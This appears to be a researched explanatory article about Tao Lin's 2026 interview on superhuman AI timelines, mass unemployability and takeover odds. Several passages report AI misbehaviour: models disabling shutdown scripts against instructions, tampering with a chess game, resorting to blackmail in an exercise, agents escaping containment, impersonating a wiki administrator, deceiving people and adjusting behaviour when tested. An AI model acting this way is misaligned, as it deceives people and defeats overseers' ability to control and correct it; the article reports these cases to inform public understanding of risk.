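# Tao Lin's November 2026 Call for AI Companies to Slow Down Dramatically

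## Who Tao Lin is and what the interview was

Tao Lin is a researcher at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. In November 2026 the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research published an hour-long video interview in which Lin said that AI companies should slow down dramatically. He put a figure on it: they should do their research at about a quarter of the current pace. Anthropic was days away from its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Within a week, news sites in the United States, India, Serbia and China had picked the interview up, mostly for what Lin said about jobs. (This Tao Lin is not the American novelist of the same name.)

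The fullest press account is *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*, published by the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal on 19 November. According to the article, Lin expects "broadly superhuman AI", meaning systems that match or surpass the best human expert in almost every field, by roughly the end of 2027. He gave that date as his own forecast, not Anthropic's position. He expects nearly everyone to lose their current job and later become permanently unemployable, meaning that AI and robots will do any paid work better or more cheaply than they can. He puts the chance that AI eventually removes humanity from the equation at around 20 percent, and the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over the world against human wishes, at below 50 percent.

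### Lin's work at Anthropic

Anthropic is a frontier AI company, one of the few, along with OpenAI and Google, that build the most capable AI models. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, has described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind as the three biggest AI companies. All three have published safety policies built on the same plan, in which staff measure each new model's dangerous capabilities and the company adds protections as those capabilities grow. Anthropic calls its version a responsible scaling policy. Lin's request instead concerns how fast the company moves from one model to the next. Anthropic's chief executive had already raised this issue in July 2026 by signing a statement, along with staff from most of the big Western AI laboratories, that asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

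Lin had been at Anthropic for about a year and a half when the interview came out, so he joined around the spring of 2025. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) gives his title as member of technical staff in *Anthropic研究员预测2027年底AI在几乎所有领域超越顶尖专家* (2026). AI companies give this title to both researchers and engineers, and outsiders can infer little about rank from it. He worked on automated alignment research and on AI control before moving to his current job in safeguards.

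Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour they can measure, and the model can learn to collect the reward in ways nobody wanted. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes the goal for the most powerful systems as a superintelligence that "actually does what we ask the way we mean it".

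Automated alignment research is the use of AI systems to do alignment research, in the hope that they will become good enough at it to solve a problem that people have not solved. Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Patel summarizes the remaining hope as AIs finding the answer while they are rapidly improving their own successors. The plan is awkward because people would be relying on research by systems whose own alignment is still in doubt.

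AI control researchers try to limit the harm an AI system could do even if alignment has failed and the system is working against the people who run it. If they succeed, a company can get useful work out of a model without having to trust it.

Safeguards mostly concern the people who use a model. Lin's safeguards work involves monitoring the requests users send to Claude and blocking harmful ones, including requests about weapons and hacking.

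Lin's current job deals with human misuse of AI, while most of what he said to Palisade concerns what AI systems might do to the economy or to human control. His earlier work bears directly on the question of human control. None of his three fields covers labour economics or robotics, so he speaks about jobs as someone who sees AI progress up close rather than as a specialist in employment.

### Palisade Research

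In an appeal to donors for 2026, Palisade Research describes itself as a nonprofit that works on "civilization-scale risks from agentic AI systems", meaning systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution introduces Jeffrey Ladish as Palisade's executive director in the episode *Reward Hacking by Reasoning Models & Loss of Control Scenarios*.

The organisation drew wide press coverage for testing whether reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, would resist being shut down so they could carry on with a task. Some models disabled the script that would have shut them down, and some did so even after being explicitly told not to.

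In an earlier experiment, OpenAI's o1 model played chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. The model tried to win by altering the record of the board or by disabling its opponent. When Palisade repeated the test with OpenAI's later o3 model, the effect was larger. Palisade attributes this to current training, which it says produces models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore more likely to resist interruption. If that is right, a model could resist shutdown without any wish to survive, because being switched off would keep it from finishing the job.

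Palisade acknowledges in its appeal that most current research of this type consists of "existence proofs". These experiments show that a model can behave a certain way under certain conditions, but researchers learn less from them than they would like about when and why it does. Part of Palisade's plan for 2026 was to investigate this by systematically varying the prompts, settings and model versions.

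Besides doing research, Palisade says it briefed dozens of policymakers in 2025, including members of Congress, and that Representative Scott Perry cited its findings in a House hearing. It also set out to reach the general public, reasoning that better-informed people can push companies and governments towards more responsible decisions. It was building a team to make videos and podcasts under Petr Lebedev, who had spent four years as a lead writer and director at the YouTube science channel Veritasium. An hour-long video with an Anthropic employee fits that programme.

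The people Lin spoke to at Palisade already took his concerns seriously. Palisade helped Nate Soares prepare for interviews about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and it found test audiences for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. A staff member has written that Palisade's briefing team expects AI systems to outdo humans at strategy within ten years.

Critics have complained that Palisade goes looking for alarming results. One of them, in an online exchange with a Palisade staff member, described the organisation's method as a program loop that thinks up an experiment, keeps changing it until the outcome looks scary, and then publishes. The critic offered this as a rough impression and granted that an organisation could work this way and still report each result honestly. But the critic also reviewed Palisade's work published before 2025 and found demonstrations that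 bad actors could retrain open models for harmful ends, that such models could contain hidden backdoors, and that a browser extension could use AI to manipulate readers. The critic thought that these projects were all frightening, but that at most one had much to do with agentic AI, their supposed subject.

The staff member agreed that Palisade had started out making "scary demos" and testing hacking abilities, and said it still made some such demos but had since narrowed its focus. The staff member disagreed about its current method, saying that Palisade publishes what is interesting or surprising and would gladly have published a follow-up study by other researchers that made a famous case of apparent AI deception look much less clear-cut. The staff look for things to investigate that current models can already do, that correspond to a step in their account of how AI could take over, and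 that will affect people who are not experts. Their standard of honesty is that someone who later learns more should not feel misled.

As an example, the staff member described a demonstration from test briefings. Participants spend a few minutes on a simple cipher, then watch an AI model reason its way to the solution, usually much faster than they did. An earlier version used graduate-level mathematics and failed because nobody in the room could follow it. The cipher version usually astonishes participants but only sometimes frightens them, and afterwards they tend to stop objecting that AI cannot really think.

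This reply concedes that Palisade selects for results that will move a lay audience, but leaves in dispute whether fright is the aim or a side effect. The staff member added that most of the research would not change Palisade's own views whichever way it came out. For instance, if models turned out in 2026 to be unable to copy themselves across the internet, the staff would still expect them to manage it in some later year. Choosing research this way makes Palisade's publications a poor guide to how often AI models misbehave, though it doesn't make any particular finding false, and the validity of the shutdown tests depends on how they were set up. Palisade is not alone in working this way. A member of Anthropic's alignment staff has said that the point of a well-known exercise there, in which AI models resorted to blackmail, was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers.

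Palisade had no experiment to adjust in an interview, but it did choose its guest. Lin is one employee who agreed to be interviewed by an organisation that worries about AI takeover, so his views are weak evidence of what his colleagues think, though this is no reason to doubt that he meant what he said.

### The date, the clips and the press reports

The video is on YouTube, and Wilkins (2026) links to it in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become "Permanently Unemployable"*, on the technology site Futurism. A Serbian article, *Istraživač Anthropica* (2026), gives 15 November as the day Palisade published the interview, while IT之家 gives it as the day Lin was speaking. It is probably the publication date. Lin told Palisade that broadly superhuman AI was about 1.3 years away, or roughly the end of 2027, which would place the conversation around September 2026. Lin may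 have been rounding, but the dates are consistent with Palisade recording the interview some weeks before releasing it.

Short clips brought the interview to a wider audience. Mark (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI could make nearly everyone unemployable*, reproduces two posts on X from 17 November. One quotes Lin on permanent unemployability and government welfare. The other reports the forecast of 1.3 years but reframes it as a forecast of "general superintelligence". The first post seems to have been a direct source for press coverage, since Free Press Journal's article links to it.

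The Serbian outlet Telegraf followed with a headline on 18 November, and most of the English-language coverage began the next day with Futurism and Free Press Journal. Blogs also covered it immediately. On 20 November, Werdmuller (2026) responded to Futurism's account in *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon* and took Lin's words from it. The Serbian and Chinese articles appeared on 21 November. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* (2026) came on 24 November, nine days after the video, and still led with jobs.

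None of these articles includes a transcript, and they quote only a few of Lin's sentences. The longest quotation is in a blog post, GOLIKEHELLMACHINE's *Who is Work For?* (2026). Its author intensely dislikes Lin's views but links to the exact moment in the video, about fifteen and a half minutes in, and warns that the wording is lightly edited. In this quotation, Lin puts the chance of AI taking over at less than 50 percent and immediately adds "I don't know". Wilkins omits those three words in the Futurism version, which makes Lin sound surer of the number than he was.

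Reports directly quote Lin's statement that an AI takeover is less likely than not, his prediction that nearly everyone will lose their job and then become unemployable, and his warning that AI will soon be more capable than "you, personally". Free Press Journal and GOLIKEHELLMACHINE separately report that he compared the future to the animated film *WALL-E*, though neither quotes him. The rest is known only through reporters' paraphrases, including the 20 percent estimate, the remark that human extinction is not particularly likely, the point that companies would first have to build billions of robots, and the statement that the forecast was personal. Reporters also only paraphrased his call for companies to slow their research to a quarter of its pace, so any conditions he attached to it are missing from the written record.

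## When superhuman AI would arrive and when jobs would disappear

Lin said in the interview that he expects AI to match or beat the best human expert in almost every field by roughly the end of 2027. He also expects nearly everyone to become unable to find paid work at some later point, but he gives no date. In the passage that GOLIKEHELLMACHINE quotes, he says only that people will move to a different occupation "briefly" and become unemployable "sometime after that".

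Several outlets applied the date for superhuman AI to the loss of jobs. Sakshi Post's *AI Could Make Humans Unemployable by 2027?* (2026) did so in its headline, although its summary said "eventually". Gupta (2026), in *'All humans will become unemployable'*, put superhuman AI "in 15 months" and the end of human jobs in the same headline. IBTimes UK also wrote "eventually" in its opening sentence, but its summary said almost everyone would live on welfare "as superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027". Wilkins wrote of "mere months".

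Either forecast could come true without the other. AI could surpass every expert while most people keep their jobs for years because companies have not yet built the robots needed to replace them. Many people could also lose their jobs to AI long before it matches the best workers.

### What would count as broadly superhuman

According to Free Press Journal, Lin gives programming, filmmaking and politics as examples of fields in which AI would equal or beat the best human expert. This standard is higher than that of most AI tests, which compare a system with a typical professional. The system would also have to meet it in nearly all fields at once, so a chess program that no human can beat would fall far short.

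Programming is the easiest of the three examples to check, because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that AI models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That measures how much code models write, but the best programmers also decide what is worth building and keep large systems working for years. A model could write most of a company's code without being able to do either.

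There is no agreed test for superhuman filmmaking. An AI system might generate a whole film without a camera or cast, or it might direct a crew of several hundred people. Viewers could compare generated films with those of leading directors in a blind test, but that would test only the first ability, and viewers disagree about who the leading directors are.

Politics fits the definition worst. An AI system could in principle plan a campaign or negotiate a bill better than any living strategist. But voters also choose a person they can hold to account, and even the best AI adviser would hold no office. Lin's example therefore makes sense only if he means political skill.

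A harder case is a system that proves theorems no mathematician can prove but loses its way in any project longer than a few days. It is superhuman at an important part of mathematics but not broadly superhuman, partly because mathematics is a single field and partly because expert work in programming, filmmaking and politics requires staying on course for months. The system would fail in all of these fields, which is too many to count as exceptions under the word "almost" in Lin's definition. A tester who used only short exercises might give the system the top mark in every subject and not discover that it can't make a film.

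Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* explicitly covers this case. He describes a system that exceeds the most capable humans and can work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. Its developers can run millions of copies. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

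Lin's phrase "almost every field" needs a similar limit. If it included plumbing and surgery, robots as good as the best plumbers and surgeons would have to exist by the end of 2027, but Lin says that companies still have to build better robots. His forecast is consistent only if he means work that someone could do at a computer or by talking to people.

Lin's definition sets no limit on price, so a system could meet it without replacing any workers. For example, a system that matched the world's best director but cost a billion dollars per film would meet the definition, but it would be too expensive to take work from directors.

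### What date Lin actually gave

Lin's figure of about 1.3 years leads to early March 2028 if counted from 15 November 2026, when Palisade published the video. "The end of 2027" is right only if Lin was speaking around the middle of September 2026. Rounding doesn't remove the gap, because any figure that rounds to 1.3 years gives a date between the middle of February and late March 2028 when counted from 15 November.

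No report gives a recording date, and the mismatch has another possible explanation. One of the 17 November posts that Mark reproduces gives Lin's figure as 1.3 years, then adds, "That's roughly the end of 2027." That sentence reads like the poster's own conversion. Two days later, Free Press Journal attributed both the figure and the date to Lin. If Lin gave only the figure, and gave it in November, his forecast is for early 2028 and the reported date is a couple of months too early.

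A couple of months doesn't change the substance of the warning, but it will matter to anyone judging on 1 January 2028 whether the forecast was right. The reports also attach no probability to the date, which is a more serious gap. A forecaster who names a date may mean that the event has a 50% chance of happening by then, or that this is the most likely time for it to happen. These two dates can be years apart, because superhuman AI might be delayed for a long time but can't arrive earlier than today.

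### How the forecast compares with others from 2026

Models that write most of an AI company's code may still be far from Lin's standard, because success at short tasks doesn't guarantee success at long projects. For example, an AI system might succeed at 90 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A project of 20 such tasks, each depending on the last, would take one person perhaps a week and a half. If the system never repaired a mistake, it would complete the whole project only about 12 percent of the time. Reaching Lin's standard therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems learn to notice and fix their own errors.

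People who expect AI to go from writing code to leading in filmmaking and politics within about a year usually cite recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree about this and discussed it with Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

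They disagree mostly about what Erdil calls a software-only singularity. In this scenario, the world's stock of computer chips and supply of real data stay fixed, but better AI systems find ways to get more research out of the same chips. This research produces still better systems, and the loop repeats many times before it runs out. Erdil gives the example of ten years of progress in six months. He doubts that the evidence justifies much confidence in such a loop, and says he also disagrees with Paul Christiano about this. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, and expects remaining weaknesses, such as the amount of data that models need in order to learn, to disappear fairly quickly.

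Kokotajlo thinks there is an over 50 percent chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil puts the chance at around 20 percent. Lin's date, the end of 2027, is about a year earlier, so Erdil must think it less than 20 percent likely that Lin is right. If Lin meant that AI is as likely as not to reach this level by then, he is at least as confident as Kokotajlo. Patel remarks that the two guests did not consider their difference huge, since even a one-in-five chance would call for a serious plan.

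Lin's employer has a timeline closer to his. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued in June 2026 that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer". The scaling laws are the observed patterns in which models become more capable as developers use more computing power. A year or two from June 2026 is mid-2027 to mid-2028, and Lin's date falls near the middle of that range. However, Amodei's claim depends on the trend continuing, while Lin presented his date as a personal forecast.

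*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Anthropic published in October, found that 91 percent of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. Daily experience may explain some of the difference. Among the staff, 59 percent said that AI cuts the time for a task it suits by at least three quarters, compared with 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work.

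The staff expect much faster AI progress than the public does, but the same survey suggests that Lin's date is early even by their standards. If AI could match the best expert in almost every field at the end of 2027, it could surely do 80 percent of most Anthropic jobs by 2030, and a large minority of the staff don't expect that. Lin's date is possible given how fast AI has improved at programming, but for AI to go from programming to almost every field in about a year, the feedback loop that Kokotajlo expects and Erdil doubts would have to start very soon.

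### From a lost job to permanent unemployability

Lin is much more confident that AI will eliminate jobs than that it will take over. He calls the job losses "the most predictable effect" of AI and thinks it "very likely" that almost nobody will be able to find work in the end. He describes everyone losing their current job and moving briefly to another occupation, until AI takes that work too and they have "no hope of ever finding employment again". They then depend on the state for income.

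AI could eliminate present jobs without being broadly superhuman. Werdmuller, who rejects most of what Lin says, argues against him that AI can take your job without being better than you, because it only has to be "good enough, and cheap enough" for someone to find it profitable to replace you. His example is the American newspaper company McClatchy, which had just cut its newsrooms and planned to rebuild itself around AI. He stresses that a person makes that decision. An employer may accept slightly worse work for a tenth of the price and dismiss people years before AI can match them, or may misjudge the technology and dismiss them when it can't do the work at all.

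AI can also take over part of a job without eliminating it, since most jobs are a mixture of tasks and AI may be able to do only some of them. IT之家, reporting on Lin, cites an Anthropic finding that 68 percent of observed use of Claude involves tasks that AI could in theory do alone, and adds that this needn't mean anyone loses a job. An accountant who hands two thirds of her tasks to Claude may take on more clients, or her firm may need only one accountant where it used to employ three. The outcome depends on how much more accounting people want to buy once it is cheaper.

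Workers could make the brief move to another occupation only if AI could not yet do that work. If AI first becomes good at computer work, most of the remaining jobs will be physical or ones in which customers want to deal with a person. Former programmers might train as electricians. Lin's claim that this refuge is temporary depends on robots, and much of the coverage left out his condition that companies would first have to develop better robots and then manufacture billions of them to replace physical labour at scale, which would not happen overnight. According to IT之家, he considers mass unemployment in 2027 extremely unlikely for this reason, and he also mentions the automated factories and supporting infrastructure that the robots would need.

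If factories made 100 million robots a year, close to the number of motor vehicles the world now makes, the first billion would take ten years. Broadly superhuman AI might shorten this by designing better robots and factories, but someone would still have to mine the metal, build the plants and connect the power. Erdil's forecasts for 2027 include robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040. That is the closest any of these forecasts comes to a date for Lin's second claim, and Erdil is more sceptical than Lin about fast progress.

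GOLIKEHELLMACHINE, whose author has worked in training and operations for more than two decades, argues that Lin entirely overlooks physical work, including that of the cleaners and lift technicians at Anthropic's own office and the people who grow and serve his coffee. It argues that automation ends particular jobs while the work goes on, just as better mousetraps have not put exterminators out of business. It adds that capable household robots have supposedly been about to arrive for five decades.

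The complaint about blindness is unfair, since Lin acknowledges in his condition about robots that such work exists and that software can't do it. But the author has found the weakest part of the sequence, because Lin's work gives him no special knowledge of robots. If robots keep performing poorly for another 20 years, the "brief" second occupation could last for the rest of many people's careers.

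### Would there be nothing left for people to do?

Economists usually respond to the idea that machines could leave people with no work by citing comparative advantage. Under this principle, two parties gain from dividing work between them even when one is better at everything, because the better party's time is limited. The best division depends on how much each gives up by doing one task instead of another.

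Suppose that an AI system and a person can both write computer programs and customer letters. The AI is better at both.

| | Programs per hour | Letters per hour | Programs given up for each letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

A company has one hour of AI time, ten hours of human time and 20 letters to write. If the AI writes the letters, it uses its whole hour, and the people write ten programs. If the people write the letters, they use all ten of their hours, and the AI writes 100 programs. The company gets ten times as many programs when people do the task at which they are less far behind the AI. So even if AI is better than everyone at everything, as in Lin's picture of late 2027, employers could still have good reason to hire people.

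However, the argument does not guarantee that people can live on what they earn, only that they will have useful work. In the example, an hour of human work saves a tenth of an hour of AI time, so no employer will pay more for it than that AI time costs. If AI time costs $300 an hour, a person can earn up to $30 an hour. If more chips or more efficient software lower the cost of AI time to $3 an hour, a person can earn at most 30 cents an hour.

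Falling prices would partly offset the drop in pay. Programs would also become a hundred times cheaper, so an hour's pay would still buy ten of them. Rent and food prices would not fall in the same way, and AI companies might push up the price of land and electricity by competing for them. A person earning 30 cents an hour could have enough money for software but not for food. The job might not exist at all, because a minimum wage would forbid it or because supervising the person would cost more than 30 cents of a manager's time.

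This is the case in which Lin would be right. It requires AI and robots to be not only capable but so plentiful and cheap that there is little reason to hire people to save their time. While chips, electricity or robots are scarce, people keep some bargaining power. They would also keep jobs where customers are paying for a human. Werdmuller thinks AI can't write a poem that speaks to the heart, and even a reader who disagrees may prefer a poem that a person meant. Such preferences could keep some people in work, though probably not "pretty much all humans".

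### What has happened to jobs so far

If the sequence had begun, people in jobs that AI can do should be losing them unusually fast. Economists at several US institutions have looked for this by comparing occupations by their exposure to AI, which is roughly the extent to which AI can do their tasks.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland published the most recent of these studies on 9 November, six days before Lin's interview appeared. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) shows that unemployment has risen further in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young workers. The increase comes from unemployed people taking longer to find a new job, not from people leaving or losing their jobs faster.

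Lin expects that, for a while, people who lose their jobs will find new ones. Kaymak instead finds that workers in exposed occupations mostly keep their jobs, but that moving into a new job has become harder. Employers may find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to dismiss someone. If this pattern continues, people without jobs will suffer first.

An earlier study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), is consistent with these findings. It used payroll data through September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Even after allowing for shocks that affected whole firms, it found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other workers. Employment of experienced workers was stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces labour rather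 than assisting it, and the number of jobs changed more than pay did.

It is less clear how much of the general weakness in hiring is due to AI. Borovičková and Macaluso took up this question for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond in August. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), they report that job-finding rates have fallen further in highly exposed occupations. But in *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they calculate that less exposed workers account for roughly half of the total decline since mid-2023. The worst-hit group, people with stable work histories in highly exposed occupations, is too small to explain the total by itself. They conclude that AI is an important factor but not the dominant one. In March, Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas had found a link between exposure and falling employment only for younger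 workers, in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (2026). They inferred that AI had so far had only a slight effect on the overall unemployment rate.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no clear effect of AI on US unemployment in June, July and August 2026. They chose that summer because 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for the damage to be visible. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but Fairlie and Wu again found no significant increase in 2026.

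These results can be compatible. Recent graduates work in many occupations, so trouble in the most exposed ones could be too diluted to detect in the whole group, and a statistically insignificant change doesn't prove that nothing changed. The Cleveland result and the payroll study suggest that young people in particular occupations are being affected, though the effect is still small in the economy as a whole.

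The closest existing measure of permanent unemployability is long-term unemployment, meaning six months or more without work. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026), published on 12 November, reports that the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025. However, the long-term unemployed make up a larger share of job seekers than before the pandemic in most age and education groups, and college graduates are no longer as well protected as they were. If Lin is right, the long-term unemployment rate should eventually rise and stay high even when the economy recovers. It hasn't begun to rise, but that is weak evidence against him because he doesn't expect mass unemployment in 2026 or 2027.

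### The unemployment that Anthropic is planning for

Anthropic has published two pieces of its own work on how AI could affect employment. A policy framework from June 2026 sets out what governments might do at different levels of unemployment, and a model from September estimates how high unemployment might go by 2030.

The framework considers some very bad outcomes. The Taiwanese site TechNews put one of them in the headline of *如果 AI 終使失業率高達 25% 怎麼辦？* (2026), an unemployment rate of 25 percent, which is about the level the United States reached in the Great Depression. According to the article, Anthropic wrote mainly with the United States in mind but said that the principles apply worldwide. The framework's central idea is that workers and society should share in the gains from AI. The company also committed $350 million to research and policy design. In *Anthropic pledges $200 million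 to research AI's economic impact*, Huamani (2026) reports for the Associated Press that the initial investment in a research fund is $200 million.

In the September model, Anthropic's economists treat each job as a bundle of tasks. 鲍 (2026), in *Anthropic又发文*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the example of a nurse. AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse write discharge instructions and can take over recording vital signs entirely. It may also create new tasks, such as checking care plans that AI proposes. The economists add up these changes across the whole economy for three scenarios. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, reports the main results for the United States.

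| Scenario for 2030 | Share of tasks that use AI | Size of economy compared with no AI | Unemployment rate | White-collar employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% larger | Little effect | Little effect |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% larger | 4.6% | About 4% lower |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% larger | Nearly 12% | More than 20% lower |

The extreme scenario is close to Lin's forecast of AI's abilities. As 鲍 describes it, AI is more productive than people at the great majority of knowledge work, does nearly all of it without supervision, and creates almost no new knowledge work for humans. This would usually require recursive self-improvement followed by rapid adoption. Anthropic's economists have thus modelled something like broadly superhuman AI, and they get unemployment of nearly 12 percent in 2030, two years or more after Lin's date for its arrival. Mark cites nearly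 20 percent among cognitive workers. Either rate would be a disaster for those affected, but the great majority of people would still have jobs.

A large part of the reason is that workers who lose their jobs in the model can move to other occupations. Programmers and call-centre staff may have to retrain for less exposed work, such as that of an electrician, but Lin expects such second careers to be brief. The economists left out advances in robotics that could automate physical jobs, so nobody in their model loses this second occupation to a machine. The model therefore can't confirm or refute Lin's claim about permanent unemployability. It also leaves out recessions and financial turmoil, including the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less and cause others to lose theirs, so its unemployment figures may be too low.

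In the model's extreme scenario, workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Because the economy is about a third larger than it would be without AI, workers as a group still earn roughly what they would have earned without it, and the whole gain goes to people who own capital. Lin said that almost all humans would have to rely strictly on welfare. People with enough shares or land would not need the state's help, so who owns capital matters as much as how many jobs there are.

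For everyone else, the last stage of Lin's sequence depends on a political decision that no government has yet made. Huamani reports that Amodei's essay accompanying the June framework proposed better data on job losses and incentives for companies to keep people employed. Amodei reserved "mechanisms such as universal basic income", a regular payment to everyone, in case AI lowers the demand for labour more permanently. The money would come from taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. A government couldn't rely on income tax, because people without wages would pay little of it.

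## AI takeover, extinction and the loss of human control

Lin expects people without work to live on money from the state. That assumes people still run the state, and he told Palisade that they might not. According to the Free Press Journal, he put the chance of an AI takeover below 50 percent and did not think direct human extinction was particularly likely. He added that a takeover could leave people alive and, in a sense, content, but with no control over the world, a future he compared to *WALL-E*.

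In that film, people have lived for generations on a starship where machines feed, carry and entertain them. The captain has almost nothing to do, and when he decides to return to Earth, the autopilot refuses to take the ship there. So the film shows both people slowly becoming dependent on machines and a machine overruling a human. It ends happily because the captain manages to switch the autopilot off, which nobody could do in a lasting takeover.

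### How the outcomes overlap

A takeover can end in extinction or in comfort without control, and either of these can also come about with no takeover at all.

| What happens | AI takeover? | Extinction? | Who decides afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize power and kill everyone | Yes | Yes | AI systems |
| AI systems seize power and look after people | Yes | No | AI systems |
| People willingly hand over one decision after another | Only if they want the power back and can't get it | No | AI systems |
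| Someone uses AI to make a weapon that kills everyone | No | Yes | Nobody |
| A few people rule through obedient AI | No | No | Those few people |

Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI often combine the risk that people will use very powerful AI as a weapon with the risk that they will lose control of it. Only loss of control could be a takeover. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry about both.

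An estimate of AI takeover would leave out the possibility that a few people end up controlling the future, though most people would then have as little say as the passengers in *WALL-E*. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by nonplus (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment. Most of this risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percent, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

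### What Lin's 20 percent refers to

Free Press Journal gives Lin's 20 percent as the chance that AI eventually removes humanity from the equation. This could be his estimate for takeover. The figure is below 50 percent, and people who have lost control of the world are out of the equation even if they live well. The newspaper's summary also refers to AI sidelining humanity, which fits this reading.

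The 20 percent could also be his estimate for a worse kind of takeover, in which people die or AI systems stop taking any account of them. His estimate for any kind of takeover would then be between 20 and 50 percent. If it were 40 percent, he would think a takeover had a 50 percent chance of ending that badly. The phrase is also loose enough that it might cover people willingly handing over decisions, in which case some of the 20 percent isn't takeover.

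Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of rain doesn't usually say "less than 50 percent", which slightly favours the idea that Lin had two different numbers in mind. But according to Wilkins, Lin had been asked whether he expects AI to take over, and "less than 50 percent" directly answers that question.

The published accounts don't make clear which he meant. IT之家 leaves out his estimates of takeover, Wilkins gives only the one below 50 percent, and Free Press Journal paraphrases the 20 percent remark without quoting it. Lin may put the chance of a takeover at 20 percent or at close to 50 percent. These accounts therefore don't establish that he gave a 20 percent chance of takeover, or of extinction.

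### What a personal probability expresses

Lin's number is how strongly he believes that AI will take over. It isn't a measured frequency, because there are no past AI takeovers to count. If he says 20 percent, a takeover should surprise him about as much as drawing the only red ball from a bag of five. People often test such beliefs by offering a bet, but this doesn't work for human extinction because the winner couldn't collect.

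In a PBS discussion carried by TPT, the presenter Geoff Bennett said that people who give a figure like 10 percent are describing a theoretical chain of events with a much more capable future system, not a chatbot that is out to kill everybody. The figure depends on how likely each step is, so two researchers could give the same figure and still disagree about what to worry about. One might think it 80 percent likely that companies build AI far more capable than people, 50 percent likely that such a system pursues aims nobody intended, and 50 percent likely that nobody stops it. Multiplied together, these give 20 percent. Another could reach 20 percent by being sure that companies will build such systems and fairly confident that they will turn out well.

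Nobody can observe the whole chain in advance, but there can be evidence about individual links. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes three major incidents in which AI agents got out of the closed environments meant to contain them. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They made some edits from an account that impersonated an administrator, with a name that differed only by a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "e". In another, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing invented human identities to deceive people.

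Moody objects to calling this "rogue" because the word makes software sound like a person and hides the real problems. The objection is fair, since the agents on the wiki were trying to solve tasks, not gain power. But the incidents make it more believable that an AI system would deceive people when deception helps it finish a job, and that a company might not stop it. Moody says OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for many months before disclosing it.

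Good behaviour should lower the estimate in the same way. Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that current AIs mostly seem pretty nice, but disagree about how well this predicts the behaviour of future AIs that outnumber and outthink people. Lin's estimates depend heavily on how nice those future AIs would be, because that largely determines whether people would live comfortably after a takeover or die. One reason for caution is Christiano's claim, in a Toronto lecture, that AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the tester wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Newsweek).

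Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI company, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while other people hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. Siegler's *AI's "No Fate" Future* (2026) goes further and says that no one knows the odds, least of all the people making the predictions. He is probably right that no one knows, but that doesn't make the risk small, because someone with no idea can't justify an estimate of 1 percent either.

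People also give similar probabilities for different events. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent for human extinction next to Amodei's 25 percent for things going "really, really badly", which could happen without human extinction. Lin's 20 percent is close to both figures but may refer to a different outcome from either.

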